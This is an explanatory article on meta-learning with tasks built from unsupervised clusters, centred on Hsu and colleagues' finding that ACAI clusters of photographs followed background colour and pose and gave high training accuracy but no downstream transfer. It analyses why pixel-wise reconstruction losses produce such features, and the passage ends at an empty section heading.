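# When meta-learning masters its training tasks but transfers nothing: the case of uninformative clusters

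## What is meta-learning on automatically generated tasks?

*Unsupervised Learning via Meta-Learning* (Hsu, Levine and Finn, 2018) describes a machine-learning system trained on small image-classification tasks that a clustering program had generated from unlabelled photographs. The system quickly reached high accuracy on these tasks, but the training did not help it with tasks that people had defined. The clusters corresponded to little more than background colour and pose.

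Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system practises on many tasks to get better at learning new ones. A conventional image classifier starts from random settings and needs many labelled examples of each category it must recognise. A meta-learner works through tens or hundreds of thousands of small learning problems to produce a learning procedure, which is a rule that turns a handful of labelled examples into a classifier. This is useful where data is scarce, and Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues (2023), in *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning*, give medicine, robotics and the translation of rare languages as examples. But the practice tasks normally need a great many human labels too. Hsu and colleagues wanted to remove that need by having a program assign the labels.

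### Tasks and the two loops

In this literature, a task is a small classification problem with two sets of images. The support set holds a few labelled examples of each class, which the learner uses to build a classifier. The query set holds other images of the same classes, and the task's score is the classifier's accuracy on them. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the learner gets one labelled image for each of five classes and must sort the query images among those classes. Random guessing gives a chance level of 1/N, or 20% in this case.

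Training on such tasks follows the principle that "test and train conditions must match" (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016, *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*). If the finished system will have to learn a class from one example, its training should consist of repeatedly learning classes from one example each, with different classes each time.

The training has two nested loops. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, defines the inner loop as the one that runs over the examples of a single task and the outer loop as the one that runs over the set of tasks. In the inner loop the current learning procedure takes a support set and produces a classifier. The outer loop measures how badly that classifier does on the query set, and adjusts the learning procedure so that it would have done better. Written out, the outer loop looks for

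minimum over θ of Σᵢ L( F(Sᵢ; θ), Qᵢ )

Here Sᵢ and Qᵢ are the support and query sets of task i, and θ is all the numbers that the outer loop can change. F(Sᵢ; θ) is the classifier that the learning procedure builds from the support set. L is the loss, a number that falls as the classifier's predictions on the query set improve. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write this as a bilevel optimisation, one minimisation inside another, and note that the levels are asymmetric because the inner loop uses the θ set by the outer loop but cannot change it.

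The expression computes the loss on the query set, so a procedure that only memorised the support images would score badly. The classifier has to generalise within each task. The sum runs over the training tasks only, so no term depends on any other task, including those the system is meant for.

### MAML and prototypical networks

Hsu and colleagues worked with two existing meta-learners, which differ in how they turn a support set into a classifier.

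Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the one that goes by the acronym MAML. It learns a starting point. The parameters θ are the initial weights of a neural network, and the inner loop is ordinary gradient descent from those weights: it computes how the loss on the support set would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. With a single step of size α, the weights for task i become

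θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ, Sᵢ)

The outer loop then tests the adjusted weights θᵢ′ on the query sets of a batch of tasks and moves the starting point θ itself, with a step size β:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(θᵢ′, Qᵢ)

The gradient in this line is with respect to θ, and since θᵢ′ already contains a gradient, computing it requires taking the gradient of a gradient. The outer loop improves θ based on how well the model performs after adaptation, so θ need not classify anything well beforehand, as long as a few steps on a few images lead to a good classifier. In their experiments, Hsu and colleagues used five inner steps during training and fifty during evaluation. For the photographic datasets, they ran 60,000 outer updates on batches of eight tasks, or 480,000 tasks in all.

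Prototypical networks, which come from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, dispense with gradient steps in the inner loop. A network f assigns each image an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as a position in space. For each class j the procedure averages the embeddings of the support images and calls the average mⱼ the prototype. It then gives each query image x the class with the nearest prototype. For training it needs probabilities as well as a verdict, and gets them from the squared distances:

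p(j | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − mⱼ‖²) / Σₗ exp(−‖f(x) − mₗ‖²)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes in the task. The outer loop adjusts f to give the right class a high probability, which moves embeddings of the same class closer together and those of different classes further apart. In a 1-shot task, the prototype is the embedding of the one support image. The matching principle holds only partly for this method. Snell and colleagues found that it was usually best to train with the same number of examples per class as in the test tasks, but that results improved when the training tasks had more classes than the test tasks.

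Both methods thus store all the knowledge that carries over between tasks in a network's weights, which provide either a starting point or an embedding. Hsu and colleagues note that both produce only a learned representation.

### Clusters in place of labels

It is easy to make tasks from a labelled dataset. A program picks N classes at random, draws some images from each, and numbers the classes from 1 to N in random order. The random numbering stops a network from learning a fixed output for each kind of image, so the network has to use the support set to work out which class each number refers to in the current task.

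The labels take the most work to produce, as the three datasets in the main experiments show. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) describe it in *The Omniglot challenge* as a testbed for learning a concept from one example. The miniImageNet dataset, which Vinyals and colleagues assembled from the much larger ImageNet collection, has 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as sideburns or straight hair. That comes to more than eight million labels, the figure *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) gives for its database of facial attributes.

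Hsu and colleagues noticed that the program which makes the tasks uses labels only to divide the dataset into groups, so it would run just as well with any other division. For useful practice, they wanted tasks that were both diverse and structured. Random divisions give plenty of variety, but the support images of a random "class" have nothing in common with its query images, so there is nothing to learn. Grouping images by similarity gives structure if the measure of similarity is sensible. Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure, because two photographs of the same object can differ in almost every pixel. They therefore used distances between embeddings from networks trained on images without labels.

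They grouped the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignment settles. The aim is a partition, that is, one division of the whole dataset into clusters, for which the total squared distance between points and their centres is small. In the version that Hsu and colleagues used, this total is

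Σⱼ Σ (z − μⱼ)ᵀ A (z − μⱼ)

where the inner sum runs over the embeddings z in cluster j, μⱼ is the cluster's centre, and A is a diagonal matrix of random weights, one for each dimension of the embedding. A large weight makes differences along that dimension count for more, so each new draw of A can lead to a different partition.

They named the whole method CACTUs, for "clustering to automatically construct tasks for unsupervised meta-learning". It runs as follows.

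1. Train an embedding network on the unlabelled images and compute the embedding of every image.
2. Run k-means P times, with a new random rescaling of the dimensions each time, and keep all P partitions. Hsu and colleagues used 500 clusters throughout, with 100 partitions for Omniglot and 50 for miniImageNet and CelebA.
3. To make a task, pick one partition at random and then N of its clusters. Every cluster has the same chance, whatever its size, so that a few huge clusters do not dominate the practice.
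4. Draw K + Q images from each chosen cluster: K for the support set and Q for the query set. For MAML they set K to 1 and Q to 5.
5. Number the N clusters in random order and use these numbers as the labels.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for as many tasks as the meta-learner needs. A single partition into 500 clusters allows about 255 billion choices of five, so the supply of tasks is practically unlimited. The embeddings are used only to form the clusters. The meta-learner receives the images themselves, because a learning procedure that took embeddings as input would depend on how well the embedding network represented unfamiliar images.

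Researchers still build tasks in this way. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) uses clusters as stand-in classes, alongside a scheme that forms each class from altered copies of one image. *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* (2026) takes its labels from models that others have already trained.

### A small example

In a workshop version of their paper, Hsu and colleagues illustrate the method with four clusters and 2-way 1-shot tasks, an example small enough to follow by hand. Suppose we have twelve photographs, six of cats and six of dogs, and each embedding has two numbers, one for the brightness of the background and one for the direction the animal faces (low for left, high for right). The program has no access to the last column of the table.

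| Cluster | Photographs in it | Image number and embedding | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dark background, facing left | 1 (1, 1); 2 (2, 1); 3 (1, 2) | cat; dog; cat |
| B | dark background, facing right | 4 (1, 9); 5 (2, 9); 6 (2, 8) | dog; cat; dog |
| C | bright background, facing left | 7 (9, 1); 8 (8, 1); 9 (9, 2) | cat; dog; dog |
| D | bright background, facing right | 10 (9, 9); 11 (8, 9); 12 (8, 8) | dog; cat; cat |

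With k = 4 and no rescaling, the best partition is the one in the table, since the twelve points lie in four tight corners. Dividing the direction values by ten before clustering brings left and right so close together that the best partition depends only on brightness. It then groups the images by four shades of background: images 1, 3 and 4; images 2, 5 and 6; images 8, 11 and 12; and images 7, 9 and 10. Random rescaling produces variety this way, but it can only rearrange what the embedding contains, and no weighting of these two numbers will separate the cats from the dogs.

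Suppose the program makes a 2-way 1-shot task with two query images per class. It picks the first partition, then picks clusters A and C from it. It draws image 1 from A and image 8 from C as the support set, which leaves images 2 and 3 from A and images 7 and 9 from C as the query set. The shuffle makes C class 1 and A class 2.

A prototypical network now has to solve the task. Suppose it has already learned to compute the same two numbers, brightness and direction, from the photographs. With one example per class, the prototypes are the embeddings of images 1 and 8. Image 2, at (2, 1), is at a squared distance of 1 from image 1 and 36 from image 8, so the network assigns it to cluster A with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³⁵), which is almost 1. Image 9, at (9, 2), is at a squared distance of 65 from image 1 and 2 from image 8, so the network assigns it to cluster C. It also classifies images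 3 and 7 correctly, for a score of four out of four, while guessing would get two right on average.

Suppose a person now labels the same six photographs. The support images are still image 1, labeled cat, and image 8, labeled dog. The same network computes the same distances as before, so it classifies images 2 and 3 as cats and images 7 and 9 as dogs. But image 2 is a dog and image 7 is a cat, so the network gets two out of four right, which is exactly chance.

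### Meta-training accuracy and downstream accuracy

The two scores in the example are a meta-training accuracy and a downstream accuracy. In the failure, the first is high but the second is low. Meta-training accuracy is accuracy on the query sets of the training tasks, which here are the generated ones. Downstream accuracy is accuracy on the query sets of downstream tasks, which have human-chosen labels and are the tasks the learning procedure is intended for. Hsu and colleagues averaged downstream accuracy over 1,000 such tasks, built from images held out of training. For Omniglot and miniImageNet they held out whole classes, so the downstream tasks used characters and objects that the system had not been trained on.

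A downstream score means little without a baseline. One baseline is chance. A more demanding one is training from scratch, which means fitting a randomly initialised network to each downstream task's support set. If the meta-trained system scores lower than that, meta-training has hurt its performance on the downstream tasks.

In meta-learning with human labels, there is reason to expect the two accuracies to rise together. Vettoruzzo and colleagues state the usual assumption that training and test tasks are drawn independently from one distribution of tasks. The classes differ, but people chose all of them by much the same standards. Vinyals and colleagues warned that their own model would stop working as the test tasks moved far from the training tasks. Generated tasks do not meet this assumption, because k-means defines the training classes and people define the test classes. Meta-training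 accuracy is then a proxy objective, which training can measure and improve in place of the actual goal.

A user without labels can compute only the accuracy on the automatically generated tasks. Hsu and colleagues had labelled validation images and used them to analyse overfitting, but chose not to tune their settings on them because the method was supposed to work without supervision. They had no suitable criterion for stopping early, so they trained for a fixed number of iterations.

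## What did the experiment with uninformative clusters find?

### The ACAI observation

Hsu and colleagues found the failure when they tried to extend adversarially constrained autoencoder interpolation (ACAI), an embedding method that had worked well on handwriting, to photographs. An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into an embedding and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from it. Training reduces the pixel-by-pixel difference between the rebuilt image and the original. ACAI also mixes the embeddings of two images, decodes the mixture into a picture, and has a critic network estimate the mixing proportion. The autoencoder learns to produce blends that the critic cannot distinguish from unmixed images.

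Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues introduced ACAI in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (2018). They tested it on two collections of digits and on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, classification accuracy from the embeddings rose from 22.74% with the underlying autoencoder to 85.14% with ACAI. On CIFAR-10, ACAI performed about as well as a denoising autoencoder, an older design. Before Hsu and colleagues used ACAI, its results were thus weaker on CIFAR-10's photographs than on digits.

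They ran ACAI on miniImageNet and CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels. To fit images of that size, they added one block to both the encoder and the decoder, each with two convolutional layers of 512 filters and a layer that changes the resolution. They describe the attempt as unsuccessful. The clusters corresponded only to a limited range of factors, such as background colour and pose. They attribute this to ACAI's pixel-wise loss.

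They then trained a meta-learner on tasks from these clusters anyway, "for curiosity's sake". It quickly produced a learning procedure with high accuracy on the generated tasks. But the learned prior, which is what the network carried over from this training, did not help it solve downstream tasks.

They report little else about the experiment, which they describe in an appendix on how they used each embedding method. They give no accuracy on either kind of task and no learning curve. They do not name the meta-learner, which could have been MAML, prototypical networks or both, and they do not give the number of clusters, partitions or runs. They also do not explain how they established what the images in a cluster had in common.

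The most important missing figure is the downstream accuracy. "Not useful" could mean that the system scored at chance, matched training from scratch, or did worse than training from scratch. On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, chance is 20% and training from scratch reaches 27.59%, so these outcomes would be close together. On the CelebA tasks, which have two classes with five examples each, chance is 50% and training from scratch reaches 63.19%.

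Anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment would have to train the enlarged autoencoder again, because the paper's code repository, *CACTUs-MAML*, lists no embeddings from the failed ACAI runs. It does offer ACAI embeddings for Omniglot and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and embeddings from another method for miniImageNet.

There is still good reason to believe the report, because Hsu and colleagues were describing a failure of their own method and their argument did not depend on it. But the observation is qualitative, so readers have to judge the size of the effect from the experiments in the same paper that report numbers.

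### Random groups and pixel clusters

The closest measurements are on Omniglot, where Hsu and colleagues trained MAML on tasks from several kinds of partition. The table gives downstream accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.85 points.

| Practice before the downstream tasks | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot | 20-way 1-shot | 20-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random partitions | 25.99% | 25.74% | 6.51% | 6.74% |
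| Clusters of raw pixels | 30.55% | 40.19% | 12.05% | 19.01% |
| None (training from scratch) | 52.50% | 74.78% | 24.91% | 47.62% |
| ACAI clusters, one partition | 66.49% | 85.60% | 45.04% | 69.14% |
| ACAI clusters, 100 partitions | 68.84% | 87.78% | 48.09% | 73.36% |
| Human labels | 94.46% | 98.83% | 84.60% | 96.29% |
| Chance, for comparison | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

For the random partitions, a program assigned images to 500 groups without regard to their content, and repeated this 2,400 times. After training on these groups, MAML scored only six points above chance on 5-way 1-shot tasks, less than half the score of an untrained network. With five labelled examples of each character instead of one, the untrained network gained 22 points, but the network trained on random groups gained nothing. MAML had found a starting point from which gradient descent could hardly learn.

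This failure differs from the one with ACAI. Random groups contain no pattern to learn, so a network could do well only by memorising which images were grouped together. Hsu and colleagues do not report the network's accuracy on the random tasks, but there is no reason to think it was high.

Images in a raw-pixel cluster at least have similar pixel values, but training on these clusters gave 30.55% accuracy, 22 points less than no training. The pixel result comes from a single partition and the best ACAI result from 100, but ACAI clusters from a single partition still reached 66.49%, so the number of partitions explains little of the gap.

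The pixel clusters may not be a measured version of the ACAI failure on photographs. Besides the poor match between pixel distance and meaning, Hsu and colleagues mention that k-means has trouble with so many dimensions. If that is the main problem, the clusters may have been too incoherent for the meta-learner to master the tasks generated from them. Its accuracy on those tasks would show whether it did, but the paper does not report it.

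### Tasks from random hyperplanes

Hsu and colleagues also made tasks without k-means, by cutting the embedding space with random hyperplanes, flat boundaries that each divide the space in two. Three hyperplanes produce eight regions, enough for a task with five classes. The program can discard images whose embeddings lie within some margin of a boundary. With a margin of zero it keeps every image, so two nearly identical images on opposite sides of a boundary go into different classes.

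On miniImageNet, MAML trained on zero-margin tasks scored 20.00% (confidence interval ±0.00), exactly chance, whether it had 1, 5, 20 or 50 labelled examples per class. These runs used embeddings from BiGAN, a method that trains an image generator and an encoder together.

Each evaluation task had 25 query images, five per class. If the system had guessed at random, its score would have varied between tasks, giving an interval of about half a percentage point either way over 1,000 tasks. The interval of zero means that it got almost exactly five out of 25 on every task, as it would if it gave all the query images the same label. Training therefore most likely collapsed and left a network whose output no longer depended on the image. If so, accuracy on the generated tasks would also have been at chance, and the result has little to do with mastering an irrelevant pattern.

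A zero margin does not always ruin the tasks. On Omniglot, zero-margin tasks from ACAI embeddings gave 62.34%, ten points better than training from scratch. On miniImageNet, a margin of only 0.1 raised the 1-shot score from 20.02% to 35.85% with embeddings from DeepCluster, which trains a network to predict clusters of its own features. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that miniImageNet needs a margin because its images are so diverse.

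### Perfect practice without transfer

For a case where accuracy on the generated tasks is certainly high and downstream accuracy is certainly low, the best evidence is a baseline that involves no meta-learning. Hsu and colleagues call it embedding cluster matching, and it uses the clusters directly as a classifier:

1. Find the cluster to which each support image belongs.
2. Give each of these clusters the label that is most common among its support images.
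3. Give each query image the label of its cluster. If the cluster has no label, use the nearest one that does.

This procedure classifies every query image correctly on a task generated from the same clusters, because each class in the task is a cluster, the support images include a labeled example of each, and every query image lies in one of them. Hsu and colleagues note that it "trivially obtains perfect accuracy (via memorization)" on the training tasks.

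With DeepCluster embeddings of miniImageNet, cluster matching scores 22.20% on downstream 5-way 1-shot tasks, just above chance and five points below training from scratch. More labelled examples barely help. With 50 per class, it reaches 26.87%, while a network trained from scratch reaches 59.63%. On CelebA, where chance is 50%, it scores 51.51%.

With 50 partitions, MAML trained on tasks from DeepCluster clusters scores 39.90% on the same 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks. With one partition, which is perhaps the fairer comparison, it scores slightly lower, at 38.75%. The clusters provided good training tasks even though they were nearly worthless as a classifier.

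Hsu and colleagues say cluster matching is weak because the downstream classes are new. The embedding network never trained on images of those classes, so two images of the same new object may land in different clusters. Their results on MNIST fit this explanation. The same ten digits appear in training and testing, and ten ACAI clusters correspond closely to them. Cluster matching scores 91.28% on 10-way 1-shot tasks, nearly as much as MAML trained on the same clusters, at 92.66%.

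Cluster matching therefore shows that a method can score perfectly on generated tasks and still perform near chance downstream. However, its failure had a different cause from the one in the ACAI experiment. On miniImageNet the clusters were adequate, since MAML did well with the same kind of clusters, and the procedure built on them was at fault. Hsu and colleagues attributed the ACAI failure to the clusters themselves.

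### Three kinds of labels

The following table sorts the results of Hsu and colleagues by how each task's labels relate to its images. The labels may follow no pattern, a pattern that is useful downstream, or a pattern that is consistent but irrelevant downstream. The miniImageNet and Omniglot figures are for 5-way 1-shot tasks, and the CelebA figure is for 2-way 5-shot tasks.

| Labels in the generated tasks | Example | Accuracy on generated tasks | Downstream accuracy | Training from scratch |
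|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | Random partitions of Omniglot | No figure; near chance expected | 25.99% | 52.50% |
| Useful pattern | ACAI clusters of Omniglot | No figure | 68.84% | 52.50% |
| Useful pattern | DeepCluster clusters of miniImageNet | No figure | 39.90% | 27.59% |
| Consistent but irrelevant pattern | ACAI clusters of miniImageNet and CelebA | "High"; no figure | "Not useful"; no figure | 27.59% (miniImageNet), 63.19% (CelebA) |

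Hsu and colleagues report downstream accuracy for the random labels and the useful clusters, but describe the result for the irrelevant clusters only in words. They give no figures for accuracy on the generated tasks, though they mention that it was sometimes lower than downstream accuracy, probably because some clusters made no sense. A run that transferred well could therefore have had lower accuracy on its generated tasks than the ACAI run that transferred nothing.

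Real clusters also mix these kinds of labels. Hsu and colleagues inspected DeepCluster's output and found that some clusters matched human classes. Others had a recognisable theme that no label captured, such as white hats or pairs of objects, and a few were uninterpretable or grouped images by artefacts. MAML still benefited from this mixture.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, deliberately corrupted some of MAML's training labels and measured its accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks. On Omniglot, accuracy fell from 94.46% with correct labels to 91.58% with 15% of them wrong and 80.72% with 30% wrong. On miniImageNet, it fell from 46.81% to 41.63% and 37.51%. All these scores are well above what Hsu and colleagues got by training from scratch, so training with many wrong labels can still help. Purely random groups are the extreme case of this kind of damage. Guan and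 colleagues also report 67.98% on Omniglot and 39.11% on miniImageNet for MAML trained on clusters, within a point of Hsu and colleagues' original results.

The closest measurements for consistent but irrelevant labels come from experiments with human labels. In *Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes*, Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2020) built two-class tasks in which the system has to tell images with a certain attribute from images without it. They trained on one set of attributes and tested on another. For example, faces with glasses might appear many times in training without glasses ever affecting the label, and then the system would have to recognise glasses at test time.

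On CelebA, with 20 examples per class, a prototypical network scored 87.12% on tasks built from the training attributes and 75.09% on tasks built from new ones. Chance is 50%, so the network lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. On a small set of ImageNet photographs with attribute labels, a simplified version of MAML fell from 68.16% to 57.46%, losing more than half of its advantage.

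These losses are only partial, whereas Hsu and colleagues reported a prior that was of no use. This may be because facial attributes are more closely related to one another than background colour is to an object's identity. Ren and colleagues did find that transfer was better when the training attributes made the test attributes easier to predict. They also tested a network trained on the CelebA images without attribute labels. With the same nearest-prototype rule, it scored 77.78% on the new attributes, slightly more than the prototypical network trained on labelled tasks.

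### Is bad practice worse than none?

Hsu and colleagues concluded from the result with random partitions that "practicing badly is worse than not practicing at all". This is clearly right for random partitions, which scored 26 points below training from scratch on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks and 49 points below on 5-way 5-shot tasks. Pixel clusters also did worse than training from scratch in all four kinds of task, as did zero-margin hyperplanes on miniImageNet.

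The comparison may slightly favour the baseline, training from scratch. Hsu and colleagues used labelled validation images to tune their comparison methods separately for each dataset and number of labelled examples, while keeping MAML's settings fixed. This could hardly account for a gap of 26 points, but it makes small differences harder to interpret.

As a general rule the remark is too strong, because mediocre practice can help or hurt depending on how much labelled data the downstream task offers. Hyperplane tasks from BiGAN embeddings, with a margin of 0.9, show this on miniImageNet:

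| Labelled examples per class | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on hyperplane tasks | 29.67% | 41.92% | 51.32% | 54.72% |
| Training from scratch | 27.59% | 38.48% | 51.53% | 59.63% |

With one or five examples, the practice raised the score by two or three points. With 20 examples it made no difference, and with 50 it lowered the score by five points. A prior that helps slightly when data is scarce can hurt performance once there is enough data to learn without it.

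The more recent *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* supports the same conclusion. It compares practice with no practice across eight image datasets, from medieval-style music notation to medical scans. Practice on tasks made from clusters of a different dataset raised downstream accuracy by 16.51 points on average, and by 24.98 points when the network also trained further on each task's support set. So practice on clusters usually beats no practice, even when the practice images come from a different dataset. Unexpectedly, the losses came from practice on correct human labels from other datasets, which lowered accuracy on photographs in 20-way tasks but raised the average over all datasets by ten points.

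It remains unknown whether the ACAI clusters were harmful or merely useless. Finding out would require rerunning the experiment and comparing the downstream score with that of training from scratch on the same tasks.

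## Why did the clusters record background colour and pose?

Hsu and colleagues blamed ACAI's pixel-wise loss, which they thought made the embedding prioritise the few properties that affect the most pixels. They did not test this explanation, but simple arithmetic supports it, and later researchers have measured the same effect in other autoencoders.

### The loss that ACAI minimises

For an image x, an encoder f and a decoder g, training an autoencoder reduces

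‖x − g(f(x))‖²

which is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, summed over all pixels. The embedding normally holds far fewer numbers than the image, so the encoder has to drop something, and the loss determines what.

ACAI's critic c estimates the mixing proportion α, which lies between 0 and 0.5, of a blend x̂ = g(αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)). The autoencoder minimises

‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ c(x̂)²

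The second term is smallest when the critic outputs zero, the correct answer for an unmixed image. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* sets its weight, λ, to 0.5. This term pushes the blends to look realistic, but a blend of two skies can look realistic even if the embedding doesn't record the bird in front of them. Only the first term penalises omitting the bird, in proportion to the pixels the bird changes.

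### A small object in front of a large background

Suppose the images are greyscale, 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. Of the 4,096 pixels, 3,072 belong to the background and brighten and darken together from one image to the next. Another 200 belong to the object and vary independently of one another. The remaining 824 never change. If an autoencoder always output the average image, its squared error would on average equal the total variance of the pixels.

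| | Background | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3,072 | 200 |
| Standard deviation of each pixel | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total variance | 3,072 × 0.3² ≈ 276 | 200 × 0.2² = 8 |
| Numbers needed to describe it | 1 | 200 |
| Variance that each number accounts for | 276 | 0.04 |

The background accounts for 97% of the variance. If the embedding holds a single number, using it for the background's brightness cuts the error from 284 to 8, while using it for one object pixel cuts the error by 0.04. The first reduction is almost 7,000 times as large, mostly because thousands of background pixels change together. Each background pixel has only about twice the variance of an object pixel.

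An embedding of 201 numbers would hold everything in this example. Real backgrounds vary in many more ways than overall brightness, and recording each variation leaves less room in the embedding for information about the object.

Pose can dominate for a similar reason. Suppose the object is a square of about 14 by 14 pixels, differs from the background by 0.5 in brightness, and moves four pixels to the side. It covers 56 new pixels and uncovers 56 old ones, so the squared difference is 112 × 0.5² = 28. Two different objects in the same position have a squared difference of only 16 on average, so a small shift can change the image more than a change of object does by this measure.

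### From embeddings to clusters

K-means also minimises squared distance, so it can repeat the bias. If the embedding keeps the scale of the pixels, the average squared distance between two images of the same object on different backgrounds is 553, compared with 16 for different objects on the same background. If brightness follows a normal distribution and k-means makes two clusters, splitting the images into dark and bright backgrounds removes about 176 of the total variance of 284, while splitting them by one object pixel removes 0.025. Even with 500 clusters, k-means would separate more than a hundred shades of background before splitting by an object pixel became the better choice.

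However, the reconstruction loss does not force the embedding to keep the scale of the pixels, because a decoder can undo any stretching of the embedding. Researchers often set the scale by whitening, which rescales an embedding so that it varies equally in every direction. In the example, the background would then contribute one unit of variance and the object 200, so k-means would no longer favour the background.

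Berthelot and colleagues whitened their embeddings because k-means is sensitive to differences in variance. Hsu and colleagues found whitening important for ACAI on MNIST, but do not say whether they whitened the embeddings of photographs. If they did not, part of the failure may come from the clustering step.

Whitening cannot restore information the encoder has dropped, and it gives noise the same weight as useful detail. ACAI's results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, show how much this matters. A classifier reached 85.14% accuracy using embeddings of 256 numbers. But k-means on whitened embeddings of the same size, using the best of 1,000 random starts, produced clusters that matched the digits only 24.98% of the time, compared with 96.17% on MNIST. The SVHN embeddings contained information about the digits, but the clusters mostly followed other properties.

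### Features that rebuild images and features that identify objects

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, studied how well the two kinds of features agree, starting with linear networks, which only compute weighted sums of their inputs. The best linear autoencoder performs principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. An embedding of r numbers keeps the first r of these principal components. In the example, the first component is the background's brightness.

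To compare reconstruction with classification, they gave one encoder V both jobs and minimised

‖WᵀVᵀX − Y‖² + γ‖ZᵀVᵀX − X‖²

Here X contains the images, Y their labels, W is a classifier and Z a decoder. With γ at zero, the solution is an ordinary least-squares classifier, and as γ grows it approaches principal component analysis. If the best encoder were the same for every γ, the two jobs would agree perfectly. Balestriero and LeCun never found this in practice, so they defined a graded measure:

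alignment(r) = ‖YᵀY Pᵣ‖² / ‖YᵀY P‖²

The matrix YᵀY records which pairs of images share a label. P holds the positions of the images along all the principal components, each scaled to the same length, and Pᵣ holds the positions along only the first r components. The measure rises from 0 to 1 as the components that best reconstruct the images become enough to predict the labels. If the labels in the example depended only on the object, alignment(1) would be nearly zero.

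On images without backgrounds, alignment was high even when r was 20% of the number of input values. Alignment was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but a tenth as many classes. On TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, alignment grew only in proportion to r, so full alignment required an embedding as large as the image.

They then checked the result with a nonlinear classifier. They filtered every TinyImageNet image to keep only some principal components, and trained a network with labels on the filtered images. The network reached 45% test accuracy with the top components, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which hold only 20%. The two sets overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The components that matter least for rebuilding the photographs were therefore more useful for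 recognising their contents. Datasets without backgrounds were again the exceptions.

A deep autoencoder is not limited to weighted sums, so it could avoid this pattern. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, with a sufficiently powerful encoder, the linear analysis holds at the start of training for any decoder, and throughout training if the decoder is linear. For nonlinear decoders they rely on experiments, in which both convolutional and fully connected autoencoders learned the top components first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly. The rebuilt images can therefore look good long before the embedding becomes useful for recognition.

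Their last experiment shows that reconstruction error does not reveal which features an autoencoder has learned. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, with identical settings except that one in each pair was also trained with a classification loss. The two in each pair had the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, but classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A large enough embedding can hold the features that identify objects without making reconstruction worse, but the reconstruction loss does little to make the network learn them.

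### Why handwriting worked and photographs did not

These results suggest why ACAI gave good clusters on Omniglot and poor ones on miniImageNet and CelebA. An Omniglot image is a character on a blank background, so almost all the variance comes from the strokes, which also determine the label. In a photograph, much of the variance comes from the background, the lighting and the position of the subject.

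The size of the embedding probably made the difference larger. Hsu and colleagues used embeddings of 256 numbers for every dataset. A padded Omniglot image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 values, so its embedding is a quarter as large. That is above the 20% at which Balestriero and LeCun found good alignment for images without backgrounds. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so its embedding is only about 2% as large. If miniImageNet behaves like TinyImageNet, its alignment on the linear measure would be only about 0.02.

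This explanation is an inference, because Balestriero and LeCun did not study ACAI or clusters, and Hsu and colleagues did not vary the backgrounds. One direct test would be to paste Omniglot characters onto photographs and run ACAI again. If the explanation is right, the images should cluster by photograph instead of by character.

### Could poor tuning explain the failure?

ACAI may have needed better settings. Hsu and colleagues adapted an existing network instead of designing one for photographs, and they don't report searching for better settings. The embedding size may also have been a poor choice. On CIFAR-10, Berthelot and colleagues raised ACAI's classification accuracy from 52.77% to 63.99% by increasing the embedding from 256 to 1,024 numbers.

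But those gains were in classification, and the failure concerns clusters. Berthelot and colleagues report that clustering on CIFAR-10 was close to random for every autoencoder they tried, including their own. They used smaller photographs and an architecture they had designed themselves, so inexperience with the method cannot explain their result. Tuning by reconstruction error would not have reliably helped either, since autoencoders with equal errors can differ by almost 40 points in classification accuracy.

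Results with the other embeddings in Hsu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the loss was responsible. BiGAN, which has no pixel-wise reconstruction loss, used 200 numbers for images of the same resolution. MAML trained on tasks from its clusters reached 36.24% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks and 74.98% on CelebA, well above training from scratch on both. So a small embedding of these photographs can support useful tasks. However, BiGAN also differs from ACAI in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Most likely, the pixel-wise loss caused the bias and the small embedding made it worse, but only a rerun with several embedding sizes could separate the two effects.

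### Do newer reconstruction methods show the same bias?

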